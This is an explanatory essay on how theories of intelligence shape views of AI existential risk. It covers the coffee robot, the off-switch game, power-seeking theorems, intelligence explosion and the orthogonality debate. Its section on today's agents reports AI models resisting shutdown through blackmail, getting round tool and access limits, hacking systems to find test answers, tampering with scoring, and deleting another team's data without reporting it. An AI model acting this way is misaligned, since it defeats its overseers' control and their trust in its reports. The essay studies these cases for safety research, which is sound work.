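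The philosopher John Searle raised a more radical objection in October 2014, when he reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. Searle had argued for decades that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). He argued that real malice requires consciousness and that computers have none, but he allowed that a person could program robots to kill every human in sight.

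Hibbard replies that the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. This seems right, since a chess program can beat people without any desire to win in Searle's sense. Russell made much the same point in a reply, reproduced by MIRI, to Rodney Brooks and others. He said that his concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

The three arguments could fail separately. A conscious machine would refute Searle's argument, but not Zador and LeCun's, because it still would not have evolved. A machine that learned to protect itself by imitating people would count against Zador and LeCun's argument, but Searle would deny that its motives were real. Someone who agreed in Field's survey that future AIs will be tools without their own goals could have had any of these theories in mind.

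### How LeCun would build a safe machine

LeCun does want machines to have goals. In "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022), he proposed a design that works roughly as follows:

1. The system observes its surroundings and estimates the current state of the world.
2. A planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores those states. Some costs measure failure at the task, and others are safety limits that engineers have built in.
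5. The planner changes the sequence until it finds the lowest total cost. The system then carries out the first action or two, observes the result and starts again.

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife across a room where a child is playing. The direct route has a task cost of 1 but a safety cost of 50 because the world model predicts that the knife will pass close to the child. A detour has a task cost of 3 and a safety cost of 2. Waiting for the child to leave has a task cost of 4 and no safety cost. The totals are 51, 5 and 4, so the robot waits.

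LeCun thinks language models are much harder to control because they produce one token after another without this check. Training can make a harmful answer less likely, but a user may still find a prompt that gets one. LeCun's proposed system would consider the safety costs every time it planned, whatever the user asked for.

The robot would still be only as safe as its world model and its list of costs. If the model failed to predict that the child would run towards the robot, the planner would assign no safety cost to the direct route. If the engineers left some kind of harm off the list, the planner would ignore it. Russell warned in his reply to Brooks that a system whose objective mentions only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extremes. A better planner would make this worse, since it would find more ways to reduce the listed costs that harm things not on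 the list.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and now develops world models at his own company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). The move has not made him more worried. In a 2026 interview with Forlini, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction.

### The coffee robot

The classic reply to this kind of optimism is instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, because it usually has to keep running to achieve that goal. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made an early case for this in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Bostrom later developed it. Omohundro argued that systems would also resist changes to their goals unless their designers did something to prevent it. The argument doesn't depend on natural selection, so the fact that AI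 systems never evolved doesn't rebut it.

In a simple version with numbers, a robot gets 1 point for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot can disable its switch first, but this costs 0.01 points in lost time. Here are its expected scores under various conditions:

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Keep people from using it |
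|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| People catch 20% of attempts and stop the robot | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| People catch only 2% of attempts | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Engineers add a penalty of 10 for disabling the switch | 0.95 | −9.01 |
| The same penalty applies, but the robot can lock the kitchen door instead | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In every row, the robot has no fear of death but interferes with the switch whenever the gain in the chance of coffee outweighs the loss from interfering. In the last row, the engineers have penalised the only method of interference they thought of, so the robot uses another with the same effect.

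Most of these rows match something LeCun, Russell, Zador or Yoshua Bengio said in a public Facebook discussion after the *Scientific American* article came out. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. In Russell's version, the robot has a button that switches off the person who might switch the robot off. Pressing the button has no downside for the robot, so any chance of a shutdown, however small, is reason enough to press it. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

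Zador objected that people would retaliate against a robot that attacked them, so attacking would be a poor strategy. He compared the killer coffee robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly natural. The second row of the table supports him, because a robot that people often catch does better by leaving the switch alone. But the third row shows that retaliation deters only a robot that expects to lose.

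LeCun had five replies to Russell. He argued that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. He said they could add more if the machine misbehaved in a way they hadn't foreseen. He also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

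The point about delivery is good. A machine whose goal ends at 9:05 has no reason to protect itself at 9:10, so short, limited tasks are safer. But companies also want agents that will run a business for years, and those agents would have a reason to protect themselves throughout. The point about specialised machines is weaker. A chess program will beat a general-purpose system at chess, but a defender would have to anticipate hacking, persuasion, bribery and much else, which is not a specialised task.

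LeCun and Russell drew different lessons from Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier after seeing the side effects. He took this as evidence that people notice a bad objective and correct it, while Russell took it as evidence that clever people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both were right about that case. Facebook could change the objective because the software had no means of stopping it.

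Toward the end, LeCun suggested that he and Russell might disagree only about the risk of building powerful machines whose objectives nobody can modify. But Omohundro's argument implies that a capable agent would try to prevent modification. An agent whose goal is to make coffee can predict that there will be less coffee if someone changes its goal to making tea. LeCun's plan to fix objectives as problems appear would therefore work worst with the powerful machines that worry Russell. Russell's example was the fossil fuel industry, which he described as maximising a fixed objective. He said it saw global warming coming decades ago and outwitted everyone who tried to restrain it.

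Russell would instead make the machine uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analyzed this approach in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance that its owner would welcome the coffee, worth 1 point, and a 30% chance that the noise would wake a baby, worth −2. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If it leaves the switch to an owner who knows about the baby, the owner will stop it when necessary, so its expected score is 0.7 + 0 = 0.7. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its switch working.

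This reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If it were 99.9% sure that the owner wanted coffee, and the owner mistakenly stopped 5% of the deliveries they wanted, going ahead would be worth 0.997 and deferring only 0.949. Engineers would need to ensure that the robot stayed uncertain, or at least that it stopped when told to, even if the owner was mistaken.

Bengio, acting as moderator, thought the dispute came down to whether people could get machines' objectives right. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not. If he was right, they disagreed partly about how much risk is acceptable, although LeCun also said he didn't think the risk of accidentally building an existential threat was high.

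### How many goals create the incentive

The coffee robot example shows that a machine without a survival instinct can have a reason to avoid shutdown, but not how common such machines would be. Alex Turner complained in a review on his website, TurnTrout, that nobody in the 2019 discussion had realised they should be debating how likely it is that seeking power would be an agent's best strategy, given what people know about the objectives it might have.

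Turner and colleagues gave a partial answer in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). To illustrate the idea, suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. An agent that cares only about where it ends up will therefore avoid shutdown in the other 18, or 75%. If it could choose among 99 outcomes by staying on, the figure would be 99%.

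The paper proves a more general result about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. Suppose the options after one choice include a copy of all the options after another, plus some extra ones. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Avoiding shutdown is often a choice of this kind.

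The proof requires a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in and always acts optimally, and the right symmetry between the sets of options. The results about shutdown also require an agent that cares a great deal about the distant future.

The 75% is not the probability that a real machine would resist shutdown, because engineers don't choose objectives at random. A competent engineer could pick one of the six assignments under which the agent accepts shutdown. The figure also depends on how one counts outcomes. If a shutdown at noon and a shutdown at midnight counted as separate outcomes, the share of assignments that favour staying on would fall to 60%.

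Trained systems are also not optimal agents. Turner, who argues that an agent need not come to want reward, has since warned against using his own theorem to predict what trained systems will do.

In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagined an agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices would tend to suit it. He found a bias towards keeping its current desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He did not find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources, and concluded that the biases he did find support a prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

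Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reply to the claim that a machine without instincts could have no reason to resist people. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the outcome depends heavily on which objectives companies train into their systems and how far ahead those systems plan. A researcher's theory of intelligence does not settle either question.

### An intelligence without goals

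Bengio became much more worried about AI in 2023, but he did not conclude that intelligence must bring goals with it. The Scientist AI that he, Sören Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2025 depends on the assumption that a system can be intelligent without having goals. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, he said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, since goals could give them dangerous drives and desires, according to an article quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). LeCun is more optimistic about AI than Bengio, yet he wants to build goals into it.

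The Scientist AI would have two main parts. One would generate theories that might explain the available data and estimate how probable each theory is. The other would answer questions by combining the answers the theories imply, giving more weight to the more probable theories. If two theories fitted the data equally well but implied different answers about whether a drug was safe, the system would report the uncertainty instead of choosing one answer.

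A Scientist AI would also treat human writing as evidence about the world. A language model that has read many denials by corrupt politicians learns to write a convincing denial. A Scientist AI would instead try to estimate the probability that a politician took a bribe, given the denial and everything else it knew. Bengio and colleagues hope this would keep it from picking up people's motives along with their knowledge.

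They suggest using the Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. The threshold would have to be very strict, because if a million actions each carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

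Such a system would be hard to keep free of goals once people started using it. Anyone could ask it which action would most likely make them rich, take that action, and ask again. A program could do the same thing automatically. This would be close to LeCun's design, in which a planner uses a world model to search for the best action. The program and the model together would be an agent, even if the model alone had no goals.

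Forecasts also influence what they describe. A prediction that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. Training that rewarded a system when its published forecasts came true could favour forecasts that make themselves true. The developers would have to design the training to avoid this.

Richard Sutton would presumably deny that a Scientist AI was intelligent, because it would have no goals. Hawkins could accept it as intelligent, because it would learn a model of the world. On whether intelligence requires goals, Bengio is much closer to Hawkins than to Sutton, but he is the only one of the three who fears extinction. He and Hawkins differ over what companies will do. Hawkins expects engineers to add goals carefully, whereas Bengio sees companies racing to build agents that can act with less and less supervision.

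### What today's agents do

In 2019 LeCun could fairly say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out their task but could not invent new strategies in the real world. Today's agents invent new strategies, some of which get around limits that people have set.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

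Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on random webpages and perform them. On a page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and giving personal data, but not submitting forms. The model completed its task, apparently without regard for the form's purpose, and an agent looking after itself would have gained nothing by sending the tip.

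Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents, in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. But Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercises, except for a few that tried to end the task, and that none hid what they had done. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

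The agents in these cases look like Russell's coffee robot. They had a task, met an obstacle and found a way round it. They didn't need a survival instinct to do that, and nothing here suggests that they had one.

To measure how common such behaviour is, researchers at the startup Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often the agents cheated, for the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that cheating included tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

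Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, so greater intelligence evidently doesn't have to bring more cheating. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that engineers can shape how a machine pursues its goals. Gemini's rate supports Russell, because it shows that a leading company released a model that cheats in most runs. And even a model with a 0.8% rate would cheat about 8,000 times in a million similar tasks.

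An agent's surroundings can matter as much as its training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how seeing teammates' work affects agents, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammates' work. A low cheating rate in tests of single agents may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in a large team. The results also suggest that cheating is something agents copy more than a fixed drive.

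The behaviour that most resembled a survival drive appeared in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company. The model read emails suggesting that it would soon be shut down, and in one run it threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that it resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios. According to Gulf News, Anthropic later concluded that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says that newer models no longer behave this way.

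If Anthropic is right, Zador and LeCun overlooked a way for machines to acquire something like a survival instinct. Claude didn't evolve, but it learned from the writing of humans, who did, and that writing includes many stories about computers that resist being shut down. A copied instinct could do as much damage as an evolved one if an agent acted on it. However, Anthropic managed to train the instinct away, as LeCun would have predicted.

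Anthropic's explanation also means that these tests are poor evidence for instrumental convergence. A model that resists shutdown because it is imitating stories it has read has not worked out that it needs to stay on to finish its task. Researchers could try to separate the possibilities by varying what a shutdown would do. A model that protects itself only as a means to its goal should accept shutdown when that would help the goal, for example when a better model would take over the work. A model with a real survival drive should still resist, even when nothing in the situation resembles a story about a rebellious machine.

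## Whether intelligence is general and can keep growing

A machine that resisted shutdown would do little damage if it were no cleverer than the people trying to stop it. Many pessimists expect machines to become far cleverer than people because they think intelligence is one general ability that engineers can keep raising. Other researchers think intelligence is a collection of skills that depend on particular tasks, tools and societies, and they doubt that anyone could improve them all at once.

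### One score for every agent

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to turn general ability into a single number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what the common definitions of intelligence share, and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

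Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which sends the agent observations and rewards. The Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
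- *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The weight 2^(−*K*(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents favour simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an agent that guessed 58 would usually be wrong.

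Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game and chess. In the coin game, which Legg and Hutter describe, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. The best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the shortest program for the coin game has 3 bits and the one for chess has 10, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, although the real programs would be much longer.

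| Agent | Reward in coin game | Reward in chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, which plays only chess | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Simple learner | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Agent that is perfect at both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0635 |

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a sixty-fourth of the learner's score. If the learner also mastered chess, its score would rise by less than 2%.

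AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. Nobody can calculate exact scores for real agents either, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to estimate them from a sample of environments in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very well, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. If they are right, other agents could score much higher than people.

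The ranking also depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess might describe chess in 3 bits and the coin game in 10, giving Deep Blue a score of 0.125 and the learner about 0.0005. Legg and Hutter expected reasonable languages to differ little, but in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a sufficiently strange language can put almost any agent near the top or the bottom. "A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence" (2025) endorses the focus on a wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simplicity.

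The formula defines a general ability but isn't evidence that one exists. A school can add up each pupil's marks in every subject, but the total doesn't prove that a single talent produced those marks. People probably have something like a general ability, because standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing, as Legg and Hutter point out. Machines might not have one, and today's models still struggle with some visual questions that most people find easy.

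Legg and Hutter both take the danger from AI seriously. In a 2011 interview on the website LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. He said the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction might be 5% or 50%, since nobody had a good estimate. Legg also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Hutter co-wrote the 2022 paper arguing that advanced agents would seize control of their own reward.

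Legg's more recent forecasts are about timing. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected "full AGI" three to six years after that. On his scale, minimal AGI can do the mental tasks most people can, full AGI can also invent scientific theories, and superintelligence is the level above both.

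### Skills, tools and societies

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because anyone can buy skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Leaving out some technical terms, the measure is the average over a chosen set of tasks of:

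(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 2 million, the first is far more intelligent at that kind of task. Chollet ties every score to a particular range of tasks, and thinks the right range for general AI is the range of tasks humans can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built on this idea might measure only how good a system is at one kind of puzzle.

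The definition gives no reason for optimism about risk, because a machine that could learn to hack an unfamiliar system after a few attempts would be harder to contain than one that needed a million. Chollet's reasons for optimism come from a 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", in which he argues that general intelligence does not exist and so cannot explode. He suggests that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days on the sea floor. He also argues that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, so something besides brainpower must be holding them back, and that most human ability is stored outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Finally, he points out that science already improves itself, since discoveries produce better instruments, yet it has needed exponentially more effort to keep advancing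 at a steady rate.

The first three points are about a single brain, so they apply less to software that can read the books, use the tools and run as thousands of copies. The point about science is stronger, because each discovery might take more work than the last even for better machines.

In 2023 Chollet wrote on Twitter that no existing AI technique could threaten humanity with extinction, even if its capabilities kept growing far into the future. In 2025 he said he expected AGI in about five years, rather than the ten he had forecast before. He does worry about AI, but the danger he described in a 2018 essay was social media companies using it to manipulate people's beliefs on a huge scale.

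Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans go further in "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" (*Science*, 2025). They call the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and compare the models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat, for example, condenses what thousands of farmers and bakers know about harvests and demand, and a language model does something similar with text.

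Their article is about who gains and loses from this technology, whether it will make culture more uniform, and what will happen to the people whose work it draws on. They treat superintelligent agents as a distraction. Describing AI as a cultural technology worked well for a chatbot that summarised what people had written, but it fits less well now that companies train models to pursue goals over many steps. A model can be both a cultural technology and an agent. The comparison with markets and bureaucracies also isn't very comforting, because they have sometimes done terrible harm without anyone intending it.

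In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, but technology has made people vastly more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that what matters is how much power people give AI, and that people can limit this power with audits, monitoring and restricted access. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did.

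Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned superintelligence as speculative, and worry more about inequality, concentrated power and the loss of trust. But in November 2025 they published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI soon taking over. Both sides agreed that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism therefore depends on their expectation that such a system won't arrive soon.

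Separating intelligence from power is useful, but a capable enough machine might gain power that nobody gave it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did this on a small scale.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better one, which could do the same, and people would soon be far behind. The argument needs four premises:

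1. AI systems will become at least as good as the best people at AI research.
2. Each advance will speed up research enough to produce an advance at least as large.
3. No bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or slow experiments, will stop the process before AI is far beyond the human level.
4. Machines that get better at AI research will also get better at most other things.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that none of this requires a single program to rewrite its own code. The process could involve many agents, people and computers. The paper also warns that AI doing more of the research is not proof that the process can sustain itself.

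Whether intelligence can keep growing depends on how much further progress each advance brings. If an advance of size 1 leads to another of size 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, the total never exceeds 2. If each is 0.9 times the last, the total approaches 10. If each is at least as large as the last, there is no limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback from AI progress to further progress isn't yet strong enough for growth to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening. They measure progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that each point currently increases effective research effort by about 9%, compared with the roughly 15% needed.

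Sceptics mostly dispute the premise about bottlenecks. Suppose thinking and coding take up 80% of the time in a research project, and waiting for experiments takes the other 20%. Even if researchers could think and code infinitely fast, they would finish the project only five times as quickly.

The usual reply is that AIs doing research could get around much of this. A company could run thousands of copies, each working faster than a person and sharing everything it learns. They could test many ideas at once and analyse one experiment while running the next. But however many copies there are, they have to wait for an experiment to finish before they can learn from its results. The economist Phil Trammell, in a piece cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), argues that constraints on parallel work could delay an explosion even after AI had automated all the research.

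Choosing better experiments helps more, because researchers then need fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill by giving 20 models eight open-ended research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist attacks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments on one chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 human experts. A model that needed 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 would have a multiplier of 2.

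Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. In the imaginary project above, a multiplier of 2.3 would raise the maximum speed-up from 5 to 11.5. TasteVal is therefore evidence mainly that bottlenecks won't stop the process, and partly that AI will match the best human researchers.

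It leaves much of both premises open. The models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. Every task had a clear score to aim for, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

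None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods, as did most submissions from the models' more successful runs. The tasks may not have required invention, so these results don't establish that AI cannot invent.

TasteVal also gave the models their problems, whereas a human researcher has to decide what is worth studying. Other tests suggest that AI is weaker here:

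- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. A brilliant idea that no person had thought of would also have scored badly.
- In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

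Forecasts change a lot if the skills that TasteVal leaves out, such as problem choice, improve as quickly as those it measures. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into an existing forecasting model, the share of simulations in which better research judgement alone caused runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, adding Jaffe and Sherburn's result makes progress self-sustaining under most assumptions if AI runs the whole laboratory, but not if a third of the budget still pays human researchers and experiments take more than about 30%.

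The dispute about general intelligence matters most for the fourth premise. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. That would be odd if intelligence is one ability, but expected if it is a collection of skills. In the second case, runaway progress might produce a superb AI researcher that was no better at running a business or an army.

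A researcher who accepts all four premises has reason to raise their estimates of both the chance of AGI and the conditional risk, because an intelligence explosion would leave people little time to correct mistakes. The experts who forecast AI risks in June 2026 also saw much more danger in rapid than in slow progress.

### Does the argument use two kinds of intelligence?

Vincent Müller, who ran the 2012 survey with Nick Bostrom, later argued that the standard case for existential risk confuses two kinds of intelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) give the case two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They argue that the first premise concerns general intelligence, which includes the ability to question one's own goals, whereas the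 orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, but a general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, and it cannot threaten anyone while it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win more games by seizing electricity or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that could realise this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than chess. They think any line between these two kinds of thought is arbitrary.

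The mathematician Olle Häggström gives the best reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips could consider whether to protect ecosystems instead, but it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would usually keep its goal. It could also understand that killing people violates the Ten Commandments without giving that any weight in its decisions.

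The line isn't arbitrary, because thinking about electricity helps a machine win at chess and giving up chess does not. Häggström mentions one situation in which a machine would change its goal for practical reasons. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would switch to protecting ecosystems if a more powerful machine offered it a mountain of paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused.

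He also accepts that his argument would fail if three things were true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but does not rule it out. Even if they are, people might not be safe. If morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human beings with something that could feel more of it.

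Häggström's reply is convincing for a machine with one fixed final goal, but real systems may not have one. He suspects that people change their goals partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. A machine trained on many different tasks could be in the same position. It might then revise its goals as people do, but the new goals wouldn't necessarily be kinder.

Müller and Cannon are less optimistic than their objection suggests. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They also say they could well be wrong, and that existential risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake. Häggström put the risk over the next 100 years at around 10%.

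### What changes if intelligence is not general

If intelligence is a collection of skills, one kind of catastrophe becomes less likely, a sudden takeover by a single machine that is better than everyone at everything. An AI would probably improve faster at some skills than at others, so people would have more warning and could use specialised systems to monitor it.

But a machine wouldn't have to be better at everything to take over. Legg and Hutter's score adds up results from every possible environment, whereas a takeover would happen in only one, the real world. A machine that was superb at hacking, deception and making money could have a low score and still be extremely dangerous.

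Skills can also add up across a group, which is how a company can build an airliner that no single person could. If Chollet and the cultural theorists are right that human intelligence lies mostly in societies and their tools, the same could be true of thousands of AI agents that divide up work and share what they learn. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a collection of separate AI services could surpass people at every task. He thought this would make some control problems easier but still considered the dangers serious.

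In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a route to existential catastrophe that requires neither general intelligence nor a takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI gradually filled those roles, these institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people might eventually lose the ability to change them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues take much the same view of markets and states as Farrell and colleagues do, and conclude that humans could permanently lose control.

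Someone who denies that intelligence is general therefore has reason to lower their estimate of the conditional risk somewhat, and to worry less about one rogue machine and more about misuse, groups of agents and people slowly losing influence. To put the risk close to zero, they also need to believe that institutions will respond well, which is a judgement about politics.

Views on generality seem to match attitudes to risk more closely than views on reward or the body. Legg and Hutter are worried. Chollet, Narayanan, Kapoor and Yann LeCun are much less worried, and LeCun also denies that general intelligence exists. There are exceptions on both sides. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects an intelligence explosion and looks forward to it, and Drexler worries without expecting a single superintelligent agent.

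Part of the match between researchers' theories of intelligence and their views on risk may come from how people ask about risk. Someone who thinks AGI is a confused idea can't easily say how dangerous it would be, and may give a very low number or, like Hubert Dreyfus, refuse to answer. The points on which Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* suggest that such people sound more worried when the question assumes the system exists. A survey could test this by describing what an AI can do, without calling it intelligent, and asking how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

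## Whether AI should succeed humanity

Richard Sutton argues that AI will succeed humanity, and he gives separate reasons for welcoming that outcome. People can accept his forecast without accepting those reasons.

### Sutton's forecast

Sutton's forecast has four steps, which he told Patel "seem clear and sure to happen": humanity is disunited, researchers will figure out how intelligence works, they will then build superintelligence, and the most intelligent things will gain power over time.

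People can agree to forbid something even though humanity is disunited. In 1987, governments that agreed on little else began to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to keep, because a country that broke it could gain an enormous advantage. A lasting ban is therefore unlikely but not impossible.

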